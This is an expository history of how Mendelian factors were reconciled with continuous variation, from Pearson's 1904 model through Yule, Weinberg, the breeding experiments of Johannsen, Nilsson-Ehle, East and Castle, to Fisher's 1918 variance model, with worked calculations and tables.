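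The result is the same with more factors. Each additional factor for which a parent shows the dominant form raises the parent's measurement by 2*a* and the children's average by 2*a*/3, so the children's average rises linearly with the parent's measurement, but only a third as fast. Pearson's model could thus produce Galton's regression from discrete factors, without any blending of the hereditary material.

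For siblings, the calculation depends on how much families differ from one another. With random mating there are four cases:

| Parents | Share of couples | Share of children who are recessive | Average of the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one *AA* | 7/16 | 0 | *a* |
| *Aa* and *Aa* | 4/16 | 1/4 | *a*/2 |
| *Aa* and *aa* | 4/16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *aa* and *aa* | 1/16 | 1 | −*a* |

The population average is *a*/2, and the variance is 3*a*²/4. The variance of the family averages in the last column is 5*a*²/16. The correlation between siblings is the share of the total variance that lies between families, which is 5/16 divided by 3/4, or 5/12 (about 0.42).

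Both figures also follow from a way of dividing the variance that Fisher later introduced in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918). This method gives each allele a fixed effect, chosen so that the sums of the effects come as close as possible to the real measurements. For individuals with no, one or two copies of *A*, the best sums are −*a*/2, *a*/2 and 3*a*/2. The variance of these sums is the additive variance, V_A, which is *a*²/2. The real measurements are −*a*, *a* and *a*, so each differs from its sum by *a*/2. The variance of these differences is the dominance variance, V_D, which is *a*²/4.

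A parent gives a child only one allele of each factor, so parent and child share half of V_A and none of V_D. That is *a*²/4 out of a total of 3*a*²/4, or one-third. Siblings also share half of V_A, and they share a quarter of V_D because they have a one-in-four chance of receiving the same two alleles from their parents. The sum is 5*a*²/16, as before.

### Why Pearson rejected the model

The predicted correlations were well below the observed ones, which for human measurements were close to one-half for both parents and siblings. Hill (2018), in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*, quotes Pearson's three objections: the correlation between parent and child was markedly greater than one-third, and nearer to 0.45 or 0.5; it seemed to vary slightly from one character to another; and it did not seem to be exactly the same in all species.

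The second and third reasons mattered because the model's parental correlation was exactly one-third, whatever the number of factors or the size of *a*. Pearson also could not close the gap by appealing to chance differences in upbringing or nutrition, because such differences add to the variance without making relatives more alike. If they accounted for a tenth of the variance, the predicted correlation would fall from 0.33 to 0.30.

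Hill blames the rejection on Pearson's dogmatism and devotion to continuous models, and notes that Pearson had assumed complete dominance and no effect of the environment. This seems a little hard on Pearson, whose calculation was correct and who took the idea of many factors more seriously than most Mendelians had. The evidence did count against the model he tested, but that model was only one special case, and he treated its failure as a reason to doubt that Mendel's laws could underlie continuous characters in general.

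### Yule's answer in 1906

Yule replied at a conference on genetics in 1906, in a "preliminary note" of little more than two pages. He argued that the low correlations came from the assumption of complete dominance. If the heterozygote lies exactly midway between the two homozygotes, the correlation between parent and child is one-half.

The earlier calculation needs only one change to show this. Let the heterozygote measure 0, so that the three types measure *a*, 0 and −*a*. Half the children of an *AA* parent are *AA* and half are *Aa*, which gives an average of *a*/2. The children of an *Aa* parent average 0, and those of an *aa* parent average −*a*/2. The children's average now changes by half as much as the parent's measurement. Partial dominance gives results in between:

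| Position of the heterozygote | Parent and child | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halfway from the midpoint to the dominant homozygote | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Same as the dominant homozygote | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Dominance lowers the correlation because it hides differences that a parent can pass on. An *AA* parent and an *Aa* parent measure the same under complete dominance, but their children differ on average.

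The Mendelians should have welcomed this point. Bateson had insisted since 1902 that dominance was not essential to Mendel's discovery, and Yule had now shown that dropping it removed most of Pearson's numerical objection. Bateson was right about dominance but could not follow the algebra, and Pearson had built his model on complete dominance. Yule understood both the algebra and dominance, and he concluded that the Mendelian theory was "much more flexible than would appear from Professor Pearson's work". Hill observes that later writers largely ignored Yule's contribution.

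Yule's note was also limited, as he acknowledged. It showed that Mendelian factors could produce a correlation near one-half, but not that they did. By allowing for both partial dominance and the environment, he could match any observed value from zero to one-half. Only a correlation above one-half was likely to refute his model, whereas Pearson's had made a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong.

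### Pearson's papers of 1909

Pearson returned to the problem in 1909 in papers on Mendelian populations that mate at random. He distinguished correlations between relatives' hereditary make-up, which he called gametic correlations, from those between their visible characters. The simplest way to obtain gametic correlations is to count copies of one allele, *A*. When the two alleles are equally common, parents with two, one or no copies have children with an average of 1½, 1 and ½ copies respectively. The correlation between parent and child is one-half, and it halves with each earlier generation, to one-quarter for a grandparent and one-eighth for a great-grandparent. Dominance does not affect these figures, because it changes only the visible characters.

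In his preface to Moran and Smith's *Commentary on R.A. Fisher's Paper on the Correlation between Relatives* (1966), the geneticist L. S. Penrose wrote that Pearson's 1904 attempt was unsatisfactory but that Pearson succeeded in explaining the observed correlations in 1909. Penrose linked the success to the introduction of random mating into human genetics. That cannot be the full reason, since the 1904 model already assumed random mating. Between the two attempts, the known result about random mating had become more general. In 1908 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently proved that random mating keeps a population's composition constant whatever proportions it starts with, not only after a single cross.

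Pearson remained unconvinced despite the better agreement. In his 1909 note on skin colour, he counted himself among those withholding final judgment on Mendelism. He thought the statistical proof that it applied generally was far from complete. He wrote that segregation, where it occurred, was often incomplete, and that where it was more or less complete it did not have to follow the simple Mendelian ratios. A matching correlation could not resolve these doubts. Pearson's own ancestral formula also fitted the correlations, and it needed no assumption about germ-cells.

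### Weinberg's independent work

Weinberg, a gynaecologist with considerable mathematical skill, went further than Yule or Pearson. Hill describes two long papers that Weinberg published in 1909 and a third, from 1910, that summarised and extended them. Weinberg derived formulas for the variation due to one factor and to several. He recognised that factors might interact, so that the effect of one depends on another, but he did not work out how this would affect the resemblance between relatives.

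Weinberg also gave the environment a larger role. He pointed out that relatives often live in similar conditions, which makes them resemble each other in ways easily mistaken for inheritance. Shared conditions can raise a correlation, unlike the chance differences that lower it. If a quarter of the variance comes from conditions that parents and children share completely, and the rest from Mendelian factors with complete dominance, the parent–child correlation is ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ = ½. Pearson's gap disappears in this example even though dominance is complete.

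Weinberg therefore denied that dominance was the "stumbling block" between Pearson and the experimenters. He blamed the biometricians for making too little allowance for the environment and for overrating statistics, which in his view could supplement breeding experiments but not replace them. The correlation between parent and child could not show whether his explanation or Yule's was right. The biometricians had some grounds for resisting Weinberg's explanation. As Fisher later noted, Galton and Pearson had found in numerous investigations that every environmental feature they could measure affected characters such as height much less than heredity did.

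British writers overlooked Weinberg's work almost entirely. He wrote in German, his 1908 paper appeared in an obscure provincial journal, and his arguments are hard to follow even in translation. He knew Pearson's work and Hardy's, but Hill presumes that he never told either of them about his own, and finds no mention of Yule in Weinberg's 1910 paper. Geneticists called the 1908 result Hardy's law until 1943, when Curt Stern drew attention to Weinberg's paper. Fisher was probably unaware of Weinberg when he took up the same problem.

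### What the early models left out

Moran and Smith describe the papers before Fisher's as resting on very simple Mendelian assumptions. Some of these simplifications did little harm. Assuming equal effects, for instance, does not change Pearson's result, because each factor alone gives a correlation of one-third, and so does any mixture of large and small ones. Unequal effects matter when the factors also differ in dominance or allele frequency, because the factors with the largest effects then have the most influence on the overall correlation.

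The assumption that alleles are equally common was a more serious problem. With complete dominance and random mating, the correlation between parent and child is *q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the proportion of recessive alleles in the population. This equals one-third when *q* is one-half, as Pearson found, but rises to 0.47 when nine-tenths of the alleles are recessive and falls to 0.09 when one-tenth are. A model that allowed other proportions could therefore give different correlations for different characters and species, which would answer Pearson's second and third objections. It could also come close to his observed values with dominance still complete.

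None of these changes could raise the correlation above one-half while mating was random. For human height, Fisher used observed correlations of 0.507 between parent and child and 0.543 between siblings. Under random mating, dominance or chance effects of the environment would pull both figures below one-half, so the data were incompatible with either. The correlation of 0.28 between husbands and wives in the same data suggested an explanation. When tall people tend to marry tall people, children receive alleles for tallness from both parents more often than they would by chance, and relatives become more alike. A satisfactory theory had to include assortative mating, which the models of Pearson and Yule did not.

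It was also unclear how to separate the effects of dominance and environment. Yule had noticed that both reduce the correlation between relatives, and he concluded that correlations alone could not distinguish them. For example, a parent–child correlation of 0.45 might mean that there is no dominance and chance differences in environment account for a tenth of the variance, or that the environment has no effect and heterozygotes lie nearly halfway from the midpoint between the two homozygotes to the dominant one. But the correlation between siblings would be 0.45 in the first case and about 0.475 in the second. Yule missed this difference, which Fisher later used to estimate the two effects separately.

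Each child receives its alleles independently of its siblings, so the Mendelian correlation between brothers does not depend on the size of the family. Several writers believed that it did, because they assumed that if four types of child were equally likely, a family of four would contain one of each. No two brothers in such a family could then be of the same type, and the predicted correlation would be too low. For one factor in Pearson's model, this reasoning gives 2/9 for families of four and 1/3 for families of eight, but the correct value is 5/12 for families of any size. Pearson had suggested the correct approach in his 1904 paper, but Fisher found the mistake in papers by John Brownlee and E. C. Snow published as late as 1910.

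Evidence that any real continuous character depends on several segregating factors had to come from crosses rather than algebra, and plant breeders were beginning to supply it in the same years.

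## Breeding experiments on continuous characters, 1903 to 1916

Unlike researchers studying people, breeders could choose the parents, keep families apart and raise several generations. The cleanest experiments began with self-fertilising plants, because after many generations such a plant is homozygous for nearly every factor and its offspring are almost genetically identical.

### Johannsen's pure lines of beans

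In 1900 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen bought a bag of beans and began breeding from them. Beans normally fertilise themselves, and Johannsen used the term "pure line" for all the descendants of a single self-fertilised plant. By 1903 he had 19 lines, whose average seed weights ran from about 0.35 to 0.64 grams. Seeds also varied a good deal within each line, and the lines overlapped, so a bean's weight did not show which line it came from.

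Johannsen then selected within the lines. Each year he sowed the lightest and heaviest beans of a line separately and weighed their offspring. In the sixth year with his lightest line, the small beans he sowed averaged about 0.24 grams and the large ones 0.47 grams. The offspring of both averaged about 0.37 grams.

In the mixed lot, by contrast, heavy beans did have heavier offspring than light ones, though the offspring regressed partway towards the average, as Galton had found in sweet peas. A heavy bean might come from a heavy line, or it might have grown large because it was well nourished, and only the line's average passed to its offspring. Selecting heavy beans from the mixture therefore raised the average by favouring the heavier lines. Once only one line was left, regression to its average was complete and further selection had no effect.

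Johannsen dedicated the work to Galton, but Galton's followers did not welcome it. Pearson dismissed the experiment as statistically incompetent, and he and Weldon thought its figures supported their own view of heredity. Yule defended Johannsen and thought highly of the experiment, but he still preferred to assume that hereditary differences were continuous. Johannsen reported three further generations of selection in 1906, but they did not change Yule's mind.

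The experiment separated two kinds of continuous variation that weighing alone cannot distinguish, one inherited and the other due to growing conditions. In 1909 Johannsen named the hereditary constitution the genotype and the visible result the phenotype. But he had not crossed his lines, so he had not shown that the differences between them were Mendelian. The American plant breeders Edward East and Herbert Hayes interpreted his results in Mendelian terms in a 1914 paper, reprinted in the Bussey Institution's *Contributions from the Laboratory of Genetics* (1919). They assumed each line was homozygous for all the factors that affected seed weight. In this interpretation, selection changes a mixed stock by sorting and recombining factors, while the factors themselves stay constant.

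### Nilsson-Ehle's oats and wheat

In *Kreuzungsuntersuchungen an Hafer und Weizen* (1909), the Swedish plant breeder Herman Nilsson-Ehle supplied evidence that several factors can affect the same character. He crossed varieties of oats and wheat that differed in colour and counted the second generation (the offspring of self-fertilised hybrids). According to East and Hayes's summary in *Inheritance in Maize* (1911), black husks in oats sometimes behaved as if they depended on one factor and sometimes on two, while red grain colour in wheat sometimes depended on three. A cross involving the ligule, a small flap at the base of an oat leaf, suggested four factors, though East and Hayes thought this case less conclusive.

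In the wheat with three factors, a single dominant allele of any factor makes the grain red, so a white grain must have two recessive alleles of each. The hybrid is heterozygous for each factor, so half of its eggs carry the recessive allele of any one factor and (1/2)³, or 1/8, carry all three. The same is true of its pollen. The chance that two such germ-cells meet is 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64, which gives 63 red plants for every white one.

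With *n* independent factors, the chance is (1/2)ⁿ for the egg and (1/2)ⁿ for the pollen, or 1 in 4ⁿ for the offspring:

| Factors | Share of the second generation with all the recessive alleles | Ratio if any one dominant allele is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 3:1 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 15:1 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 63:1 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 255:1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,575:1 |

The same calculation applies to size. If one pure parent has all the alleles for large size and the other all those for small size, each parental type should reappear in 1 of 4ⁿ second-generation plants, where n is the number of factors. With ten factors, a breeder would need about a million plants to expect one as small as the smaller parent. A breeder with a few hundred would see only intermediate plants and might conclude that the parental characters had blended permanently.

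Even three factors are easy to miss, because someone who raised 50 plants from a 63:1 cross would have about a 45 per cent chance of seeing no white grain. The third generation is more informative, because red plants that look alike have different offspring. Of every 64 plants in the second generation, one should be white and 37 should be red and have only red descendants. Another 8 should give red and white in the ratio 63:1, 12 should give 15:1, and 6 should give 3:1. Nilsson-Ehle's case for three factors relied largely on such third-generation families.

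He tested this again in a cross reported in 1911. Both parents had red grains, but he thought that a different factor produced the colour in each. If so, the hybrid would carry one dominant allele of each factor, and 1 in 16 of its offspring should inherit neither and be white. The hybrids were red, and the second generation had 52 red plants and 5 white ones, close to the expected 53 and 4. The two factors explained how red parents could have white grandchildren without any mutation or throwback to an older ancestor.

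### Maize and the spread of the second generation

Colour was convenient because a plant either had it or did not. East and Hayes found a case in maize between such sharp differences and continuous variation. Two separate factors make the seed yellow, and the colour fades step by step as the number of dominant alleles falls from four to none. With more factors and some variation due to soil and weather, the classes would merge into a distribution close to the normal curve, much as Bateson and Saunders had suggested for human height.

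Counting the offspring in each class no longer works once the classes merge. In a later cross between two popcorns, Hayes and East classed 24 of 263 ears as fully pointed, whereas two factors would give about 16. They admitted that they had sorted the ears by eye and that many intermediate ears were hard to place.

Breeders could instead compare how much the generations vary, a test that does not require identifying individual factors. When breeders cross two pure lines, all the first-generation hybrids have the same alleles, so any variation among them must come from the environment. If the hybrids' germ-cells carried a true blend, the second generation would be as uniform as the first. If several factors segregate, the second generation contains many different combinations of them and should vary more. Part of that extra variation is inherited, so plants selected from different parts of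 the range should have different offspring in the third generation.

East and Hayes studied plant height, ear length, seed weight and the number of rows on the cob in maize. In one cross between a short and a tall variety, the second generation ranged from the lowest height class of the short parent to the highest class of the tall one. Its coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread as a percentage of the average, was at least 50 per cent higher than the first generation's in every case. The first-generation hybrids were nearly as tall as the tall parent, which East and Hayes attributed to the extra vigour of crossbred maize rather than to dominance.

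The third generation gave some evidence that row number was inherited. From one cross, East and Hayes planted a second-generation ear with 8 rows and another with 12. The 8-rowed ear produced 94 ears, of which 32 had 8 rows. The 12-rowed ear produced 180, of which 4 had 8 rows and 116 had 12.

Maize was not ideal for this work because it does not normally fertilise itself and its pollen drifts widely. One parent variety had from 12 to 20 rows of kernels, so its hybrids did not all carry the same alleles. In a cross with that variety, three of the four second-generation families had no wider range of row numbers than the first generation. East and Hayes thought segregation was beyond question, but they conceded that a believer in selection could fairly explain the row-number results another way. They did not try to estimate how many factors were involved.

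### Flower length in tobacco

East chose a better plant and character for his next experiments. In *Nicotiana*, the tobacco genus, growing conditions hardly affect the length of the corolla, the tube formed by the petals. He crossed the small-flowered *N. langsdorffii*, which almost always fertilises itself, with the much longer-flowered *N. alata*. The figures below are from his 1916 report, also in the Bussey Institution volume. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

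| Plants | Number measured | Average length (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N. langsdorffii* | 69 | 21.4 | 1.2 |
| *N. alata* | 49 | 81.8 | 5.1 |
| First generation | 46 | 40.8 | 2.2 |
| Second generation | 581 | 38.3 | 6.0 |
| Third generation, from a 21 mm plant | 50 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Third generation, from a 23 mm plant | 51 | 22.7 | 1.2 |
| Third generation, from a 37 mm plant | 50 | 35.4 | 1.6 |
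| Third generation, from a 40 mm plant | 48 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| Third generation, from a 60 mm plant | 168 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| Third generation, from a 63 mm plant | 71 | 52.0 | 5.5 |

The first and second generations had similar averages, but the variance rose from about 5 in the first to about 36 in the second. If the first generation's variance measures the effect of the environment, segregation accounts for the other 31, or about 87 per cent of the second generation's variance. East remarked that the extreme plants of the second generation could not be expected in the first "if the whole of New England were planted with them".

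The third generation confirmed that the differences were inherited. The families' averages ran from 21 to 53 mm, whereas all would have been about 38 mm if the second-generation plants had differed only because of their surroundings. Three of the families were as uniform as the parent species and others still varied widely, as one would expect if some plants were homozygous for most of the factors and others were not. Flowering time followed the same pattern. Ten third-generation families began to flower as much as 25 days apart, and six of them were very uniform.

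East also answered an objection from critics of Mendelism, who held that small hybrids would have smaller offspring than large hybrids. Under Mendelian theory this should not happen, because hybrids between two pure lines differ only through the environment. He raised five second-generation populations from hybrids of different sizes and found no such effect. The test was not very severe, because the hybrids he bred from differed by 8 mm at most.

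Botanists had seen much of this before but lacked the theory to explain it. In the 1860s the French botanist Charles Naudin made what East believed was the same cross. He raised 118 hybrids of "the most uniform appearance" and saw later generations become more and more diverse. He suggested that the two species' natures separated in the pollen and ovules, but he treated each nature as a whole, not as a set of independent factors. East's crosses also produced families that were intermediate between the two species and bred as true as either, so an intermediate form could be permanent even though nothing had blended. These families matched a plant that botanists had named as a separate species, *N. commutata*.

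East's figures do not establish how many factors affected flower length. No second-generation plant had flowers as long as those of *N. alata*, but the one with 21 mm flowers matched *N. langsdorffii* and bred true. If there were four factors with equal effects, 581 plants should include about two of each parental type, whereas with ten factors even one such plant would be very unlikely. These expectations would change if the factors had unequal effects, or if some lay on the same chromosome and so tended to be inherited together.

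The effects of the alleles also did not simply add up in millimetres. The midpoint between the parents is 51.6 mm, but the hybrids averaged 40.8 mm, much closer to the 41.8 mm expected if each allele multiplied the length by a fixed proportion. In another of East's tobacco crosses, which Macmillan's *Applying Statistics to the Study of a Polygenic Characteristic* describes, the hybrids fell about halfway between the parents, as expected if the effects were additive. The general test works in either case because it requires only that the hybrids be uniform and that their offspring vary.

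### Castle's hooded rats

Many biologists had concluded from Johannsen's bean experiments that selection could only isolate types already present. William Castle, East's colleague at the Bussey Institution, had evidence that seemed to contradict this. From 1907 he bred hooded rats, which are white with a dark head and shoulders and a dark stripe down the back. The hooded pattern is recessive to a fully coloured coat and follows Mendel's 3:1 ratio, so it depends on one main factor. But the size of the dark area varies continuously. Castle graded it on a scale from −4 for an almost white rat to +6 for an almost black one, and bred from the darkest rats in one line and the palest in another.

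Both lines changed steadily, and within about a dozen generations they had moved beyond the range of the original stock. Castle and John Phillips, who reported the results in 1914, also reversed selection in some families, and the pattern moved back. Castle concluded that the hooded factor itself was variable and that selection had altered it. That conclusion challenged the Mendelian scheme, in which a factor passes through crosses unchanged.

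East and others replied that the main factor was constant and that selection had accumulated modifying factors, each of which slightly enlarged or reduced the dark area. This could explain why selection produced rats outside the original range. Suppose that ten modifiers affect the pattern, and that the dark and pale alleles of each are equally common. If the rats mate at random, only about one in a million will have only dark alleles. If selection raises the proportion of dark alleles to nine-tenths for every modifier, the proportion of such rats rises to 0.9²⁰, or about one in eight. A type that nobody would have seen in the original stock is now common, although no factor has changed. Johannsen's beans did not respond to selection because a pure line has no such differences to recombine.

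Castle resisted this explanation for years, but he ran an experiment that could decide the matter. He crossed both selected lines with wild rats, which have fully coloured coats, and bred from the hybrids. About a quarter of the second generation were hooded. These rats had inherited both copies of the hooded factor from the selected line, but only about half of their other factors. Castle repeated the process twice, each time starting with the hooded rats from the previous round. Each round halved the selected line's share of the other factors, leaving about an eighth after three. The pale line should have stayed pale if selection had changed the hooded factor itself. If selection had instead accumulated modifiers, the wild rats' modifiers should have replaced them, making the two lines alike.

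The pale line's average rose from about −2½ to about +2½ over the three rounds, while the dark line's fell only slightly, to about +3. In 1919 Castle published a correction and accepted that modifying factors explained his results. His change of mind carries some weight because he had defended the opposite view in print for more than a decade and had designed the selection experiment himself. It also helped remove an obstacle to reconciling Mendelism with Darwin's gradual selection. Selection on small differences could carry a population well past its old limits, as Pearson and Weldon had believed, and it could do so by sorting constant Mendelian factors.

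### From selected crosses to human populations

These experiments made it credible that many continuous characters depend on several Mendelian factors. They did not show that this was true of human height or explain the correlations Pearson had measured.

A cross reveals only the factors in which its parents differ. East and Hayes crossed two varieties of maize that both typically had 12 rows and found no wider range of row numbers among the descendants. Breeders usually chose parents that differed as much as possible, so that segregation would be easy to see. The variance of the second generation therefore depends on which two varieties were crossed, and another pair might give a very different figure. Bernardo notes that the same is true in modern plant breeding, where estimates of genetic variance from one such cross apply only within that cross.

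The experimental populations also differed from human populations in their allele proportions and mating. After a cross between two pure lines, the two alleles of each factor that differs between the lines are equally common, as in Pearson's 1904 model. East and Nilsson-Ehle then let their hybrids self-fertilise.

Measuring the environment's effect was the hardest part to transfer to humans. East could estimate it from 46 hybrids that all had the same alleles. Human populations contain no pure lines to cross, so nobody could raise a genetically uniform generation of people and measure how much they varied. Any estimate for human height had to come from the resemblance between relatives, which no theory published by 1916 could fully explain.

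## Fisher's model: how many discrete factors give a continuous distribution

Fisher had finished a paper on the correlations between relatives by the summer of 1916, but it was published more than two years later. He had been thinking about the problem since he was a mathematics undergraduate. In the autumn of 1911, he gave a talk called "Mendelism and Biometry" to the Cambridge University Eugenics Society, which he had helped to found. According to Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, he outlined Mendelian genetics and explained how it might account for the correlations that Galton had observed between parents and children. Eugenics was Galton's word for improving the human stock. Fisher told the society that biometry mattered to eugenists because Galton had used it to show that people inherit mental characters as strongly as physical ones. His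 later paper on the subject does not mention eugenics.

Fisher sent the paper to the Royal Society, where its two referees, Pearson and Bateson's collaborator Punnett, came from opposite sides of the old dispute. Neither Pearson (*Referee's report by Karl Pearson*, 1916) nor Punnett (*Referee's report by Reginal Crundall Punnett*, 1916) recommended the paper for either of the Society's journals. White (2013), in *Peer reviewers rejected Fisher's paper that defined variance*, treats this as a rejection, but a reader replied that the Society did not reject the paper and that the referees felt unable to judge parts of it. The two accounts may differ only over whether there was a formal rejection. White relies on the historian William Provine, who wrote that the referees suggested withdrawing the paper, so the Society may never have had to refuse it.

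The naturalist J. Arthur Thomson then communicated the paper to the Royal Society of Edinburgh, which received it in June 1918 and published it on 1 October, when Fisher was 28.

The idea that many factors could produce continuous variation was already old by 1918. According to Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, Fisher's major contribution was to model mathematically how such factors act in a freely breeding population. He hypothesized that many Mendelian factors determine characters such as height. Under this hypothesis, siblings differ because heterozygous parents pass different alleles to different children.

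### One factor with three values

Fisher began with a single factor. An individual can have one of three genotypes, or combinations of alleles, and he gave each a measurement and a frequency:

| Genotype | Measurement | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| *AA* | *a* | *P* |
| *Aa* | *d* | 2*Q* |
| *aa* | −*a* | *R* |

Here *a* on its own is half the difference between the two homozygotes, not an allele, and zero is the midpoint between them. The heterozygote lies at a distance *d* from that midpoint, so *d* measures dominance. Dominance is absent if *d* is zero and complete if *d* equals *a*. Fisher also allowed heterozygotes to fall outside the range of the two homozygotes.

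The average, *m*, is each measurement multiplied by its share of the population:

*m* = *Pa* + 2*Qd* − *Ra*

The variance due to this factor is then:

variance = *P*(*a* − *m*)² + 2*Q*(*d* − *m*)² + *R*(*a* + *m*)²

Suppose *a* is one inch, there is no dominance, and the two alleles are equally common. With random mating, the three genotypes make up 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of the population. The average is zero and the variance is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4, or 1/2. With complete dominance, as in Pearson's 1904 model, the average would be 1/2 and the variance 3/4.

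Now suppose there is no dominance but *A* makes up nine-tenths of the alleles. The three shares become 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, the average rises to 0.8, and the variance falls to 0.18. Replacing one allele with the other still changes a person's height by an inch, but the variance is much smaller because most people now have the same genotype.

Unlike Pearson, Fisher let *a*, *d* and the frequencies differ from factor to factor, which made his model far more general.

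### Adding variances

Suppose a second factor affects the same character. If one factor moves a person *x* inches from the average and the other moves the same person *y* inches, the total deviation is *x* + *y*, and its square is *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². When the factors are independent, positive and negative values of *xy* cancel across the population. Only the averages of *x*² and *y*² remain, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the two variances. The same holds for any number of independent factors.

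Statisticians usually described the spread of measurements by the standard deviation, but the standard deviations of independent causes do not add. Two such causes with standard deviations of 3 and 4 inches together give a standard deviation of 5 inches, not 7. Their squares do add (9 + 16 = 25), so the first cause accounts for 36 per cent of the total of 25 and the second for 64 per cent. Fisher therefore proposed using the square when dividing variability among its causes. He named this quantity, which was already familiar but had lacked a convenient name, the variance. Charlesworth and Edwards note that the phrase "analysis of variance", now the name of one of the most widely used methods in statistics, occurs only in the paper's table of contents.

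Fisher also warned against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", because they hide the difference between an individual and a population. If a factor accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in height, that percentage describes how people differ from one another, not how much of any one person's height comes from the factor. It can change when the population changes, even if the factor acts on each person as before.

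East's tobacco plants show how misleading the phrase can be. His first-generation hybrids all had the same alleles, so the environment caused all the variance in their flower length. But heredity was the main reason their flowers were about twice as long as those of one parent species and half as long as those of the other.

If the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5, sons whose fathers are all the same height have 1 − 0.5², or three-quarters, of the variance of sons in general. Fisher described the other quarter as "accounted for" by the father's height. Moran and Smith point out that this quarter need not come entirely from the father's alleles, because if tall men tend to marry tall women, a father's height also gives some information about the alleles the mother passed on.

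### Why the sum approaches a normal curve

The sum of the variances gives a character's spread but not the shape of its distribution. Human measurements follow the bell-shaped normal curve quite closely, and Fisher needed to show that a sum of discrete factors would too.

He compared the two shapes with two measures. The first, for skewness, or lopsidedness, is the square of the average cubed deviation, divided by the cube of the variance. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution. The second, now called kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by the square of the variance. It depends mainly on how much of the distribution lies far from the average, and it is 3 for a normal curve.

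Fisher's measure of skewness is the square of the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the variance. The average cubed deviation and the variance both add across independent factors, so with *n* equal factors each is *n* times its value for one factor. The numerator is then *n*² times as large and the denominator *n*³ times as large, which makes the skewness 1/*n* of its value for a single factor.

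The average fourth power minus three times the square of the variance adds across factors, though the average fourth power alone does not. This difference is zero for a normal curve. For *n* equal factors, it is *n* times as large as for one, while the square of the variance is *n*² times as large, so the gap between the kurtosis and 3 also shrinks to 1/*n* of its size for one factor. Fisher's formulas also covered unequal factors, and he concluded that both measures differ from their normal values by amounts of the order of 1/*n*.

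A distribution can match the normal curve on both measures and still have a different shape, so this calculation is not quite a proof. Moran and Smith call it "merely illustrative". The full justification is the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of the sum of many independent quantities approaches a normal curve if each quantity is negligible compared with the total.

### A worked example

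In the simplest case, with equal factors, equally common alleles, no dominance and *a* equal to one inch, the deviations for one factor are −1, 0 and 1, in the proportions 1:2:1. The average fourth power is 1/2 and the square of the variance is 1/4, so the kurtosis is 2.0, well below the normal distribution's 3.

With two factors, height depends only on how many of a person's four alleles are for tallness. There are five classes, from two inches below the average to two inches above it, in the proportions 1:4:6:4:1. In general, *n* factors give 2*n* + 1 classes and a kurtosis of 3 − 1/*n*:

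| Factors | Classes | Share in the middle class | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 24.6% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 21 | 17.6% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 201 | 5.6% | 2.99 |

Ten factors allow 59,049 genotypes, but these fall into only 21 height classes because many genotypes give the same height. The distribution is already very close to normal. About 73.7 per cent of people belong to the five middle classes, and a normal curve with the same variance has 73.6 per cent of its area over the same range.

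Dominance slows the approach to a normal distribution if it always acts in the same direction. If the allele for tallness is completely dominant in every factor, the distribution has a longer tail on the short side, and Fisher's measure of skewness is 4/(3*n*), or 0.13 for ten factors. But if the dominant allele increases height in some factors and reduces it in others, the cubed deviations have opposite signs and partly or wholly cancel.

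### How the environment fills the gaps

The environment blurs the twenty-one classes, which are an inch apart, into a continuous curve. The ten factors in the example together have a variance of 5. If chance differences in nutrition and health add another 1.25, the total is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 2.5 inches, about the same as in Galton's data. Heredity then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, about the figure that Charlesworth and Edwards give for human height today.

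The environmental part has a standard deviation of about 1.1 inches, slightly more than the gap between neighbouring classes. Many people in one class will therefore be taller than many people in the next class up, and no trace of the steps will remain. Much less environmental variation would be enough to hide the steps. If environmental effects followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of half an inch, they would make up only about 5 per cent of the variance, but the peaks near the middle of the distribution would rise only about 3 per cent above the dips between them.

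Charlesworth and Edwards simulated a cross between two lines that differed in ten genes with equal additive effects. The 100 individuals in the first generation had identical genotypes, but the environment alone spread them over a continuous range, with a variance of 0.0238. In the second generation, the genes segregated and the variance among 100 individuals was 0.0335, only just large enough for a statistical test to distinguish it from that of the first. Charlesworth and Edwards think the difficulty of detecting this increase in small samples helps to explain why biologists believed for so long that inheritance blends.

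A smooth curve is also weak evidence of how many factors lie behind it. If the environment accounts for a fifth of the variance, three equal factors would give a kurtosis of about 2.79 and ten would give 2.94. In a random sample of 928 people, the number of adult children in Galton's study, the kurtosis would have a standard error of about 0.16, so Galton could not have distinguished ten factors from a thousand, and even three would have been hard to rule out. He had also explained the same curve without any Mendelian factors. Fisher had shown that Mendelian factors were compatible with the normal curve, but for positive evidence he had to turn to the correlations between relatives.

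### What happens when the assumptions fail

The argument for normality requires many independent factors whose individual effects are small and additive. Turelli (2017), in *Fisher's infinitesimal model*, notes that Fisher stated openly that each factor's contribution must be negligible compared with the total, but left implicit that the factors have broadly similar effects and that these mostly add.

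If one factor has a large effect, the others cannot fully hide it. When alleles are equally common and there is no dominance, the kurtosis falls short of 3 by the sum of the squares of the factors' shares of the variance. If one factor has half the variance and a great many tiny ones share the rest, the kurtosis is 3 − 1/4, or 2.75, the same as for four equal factors alone. Dividing the rest among even more tiny factors would not raise it above 2.75. The distribution still has a single peak. If the large factor has nine-tenths of the variance, three humps appear in the proportions 1:2:1, and complete dominance would merge two of them to give 3:1. Mendel's long- and short-stemmed peas were an extreme case of this. The same model can therefore produce both Mendel's separate classes and Galton's smooth curve, depending on how the variance is divided among the factors.

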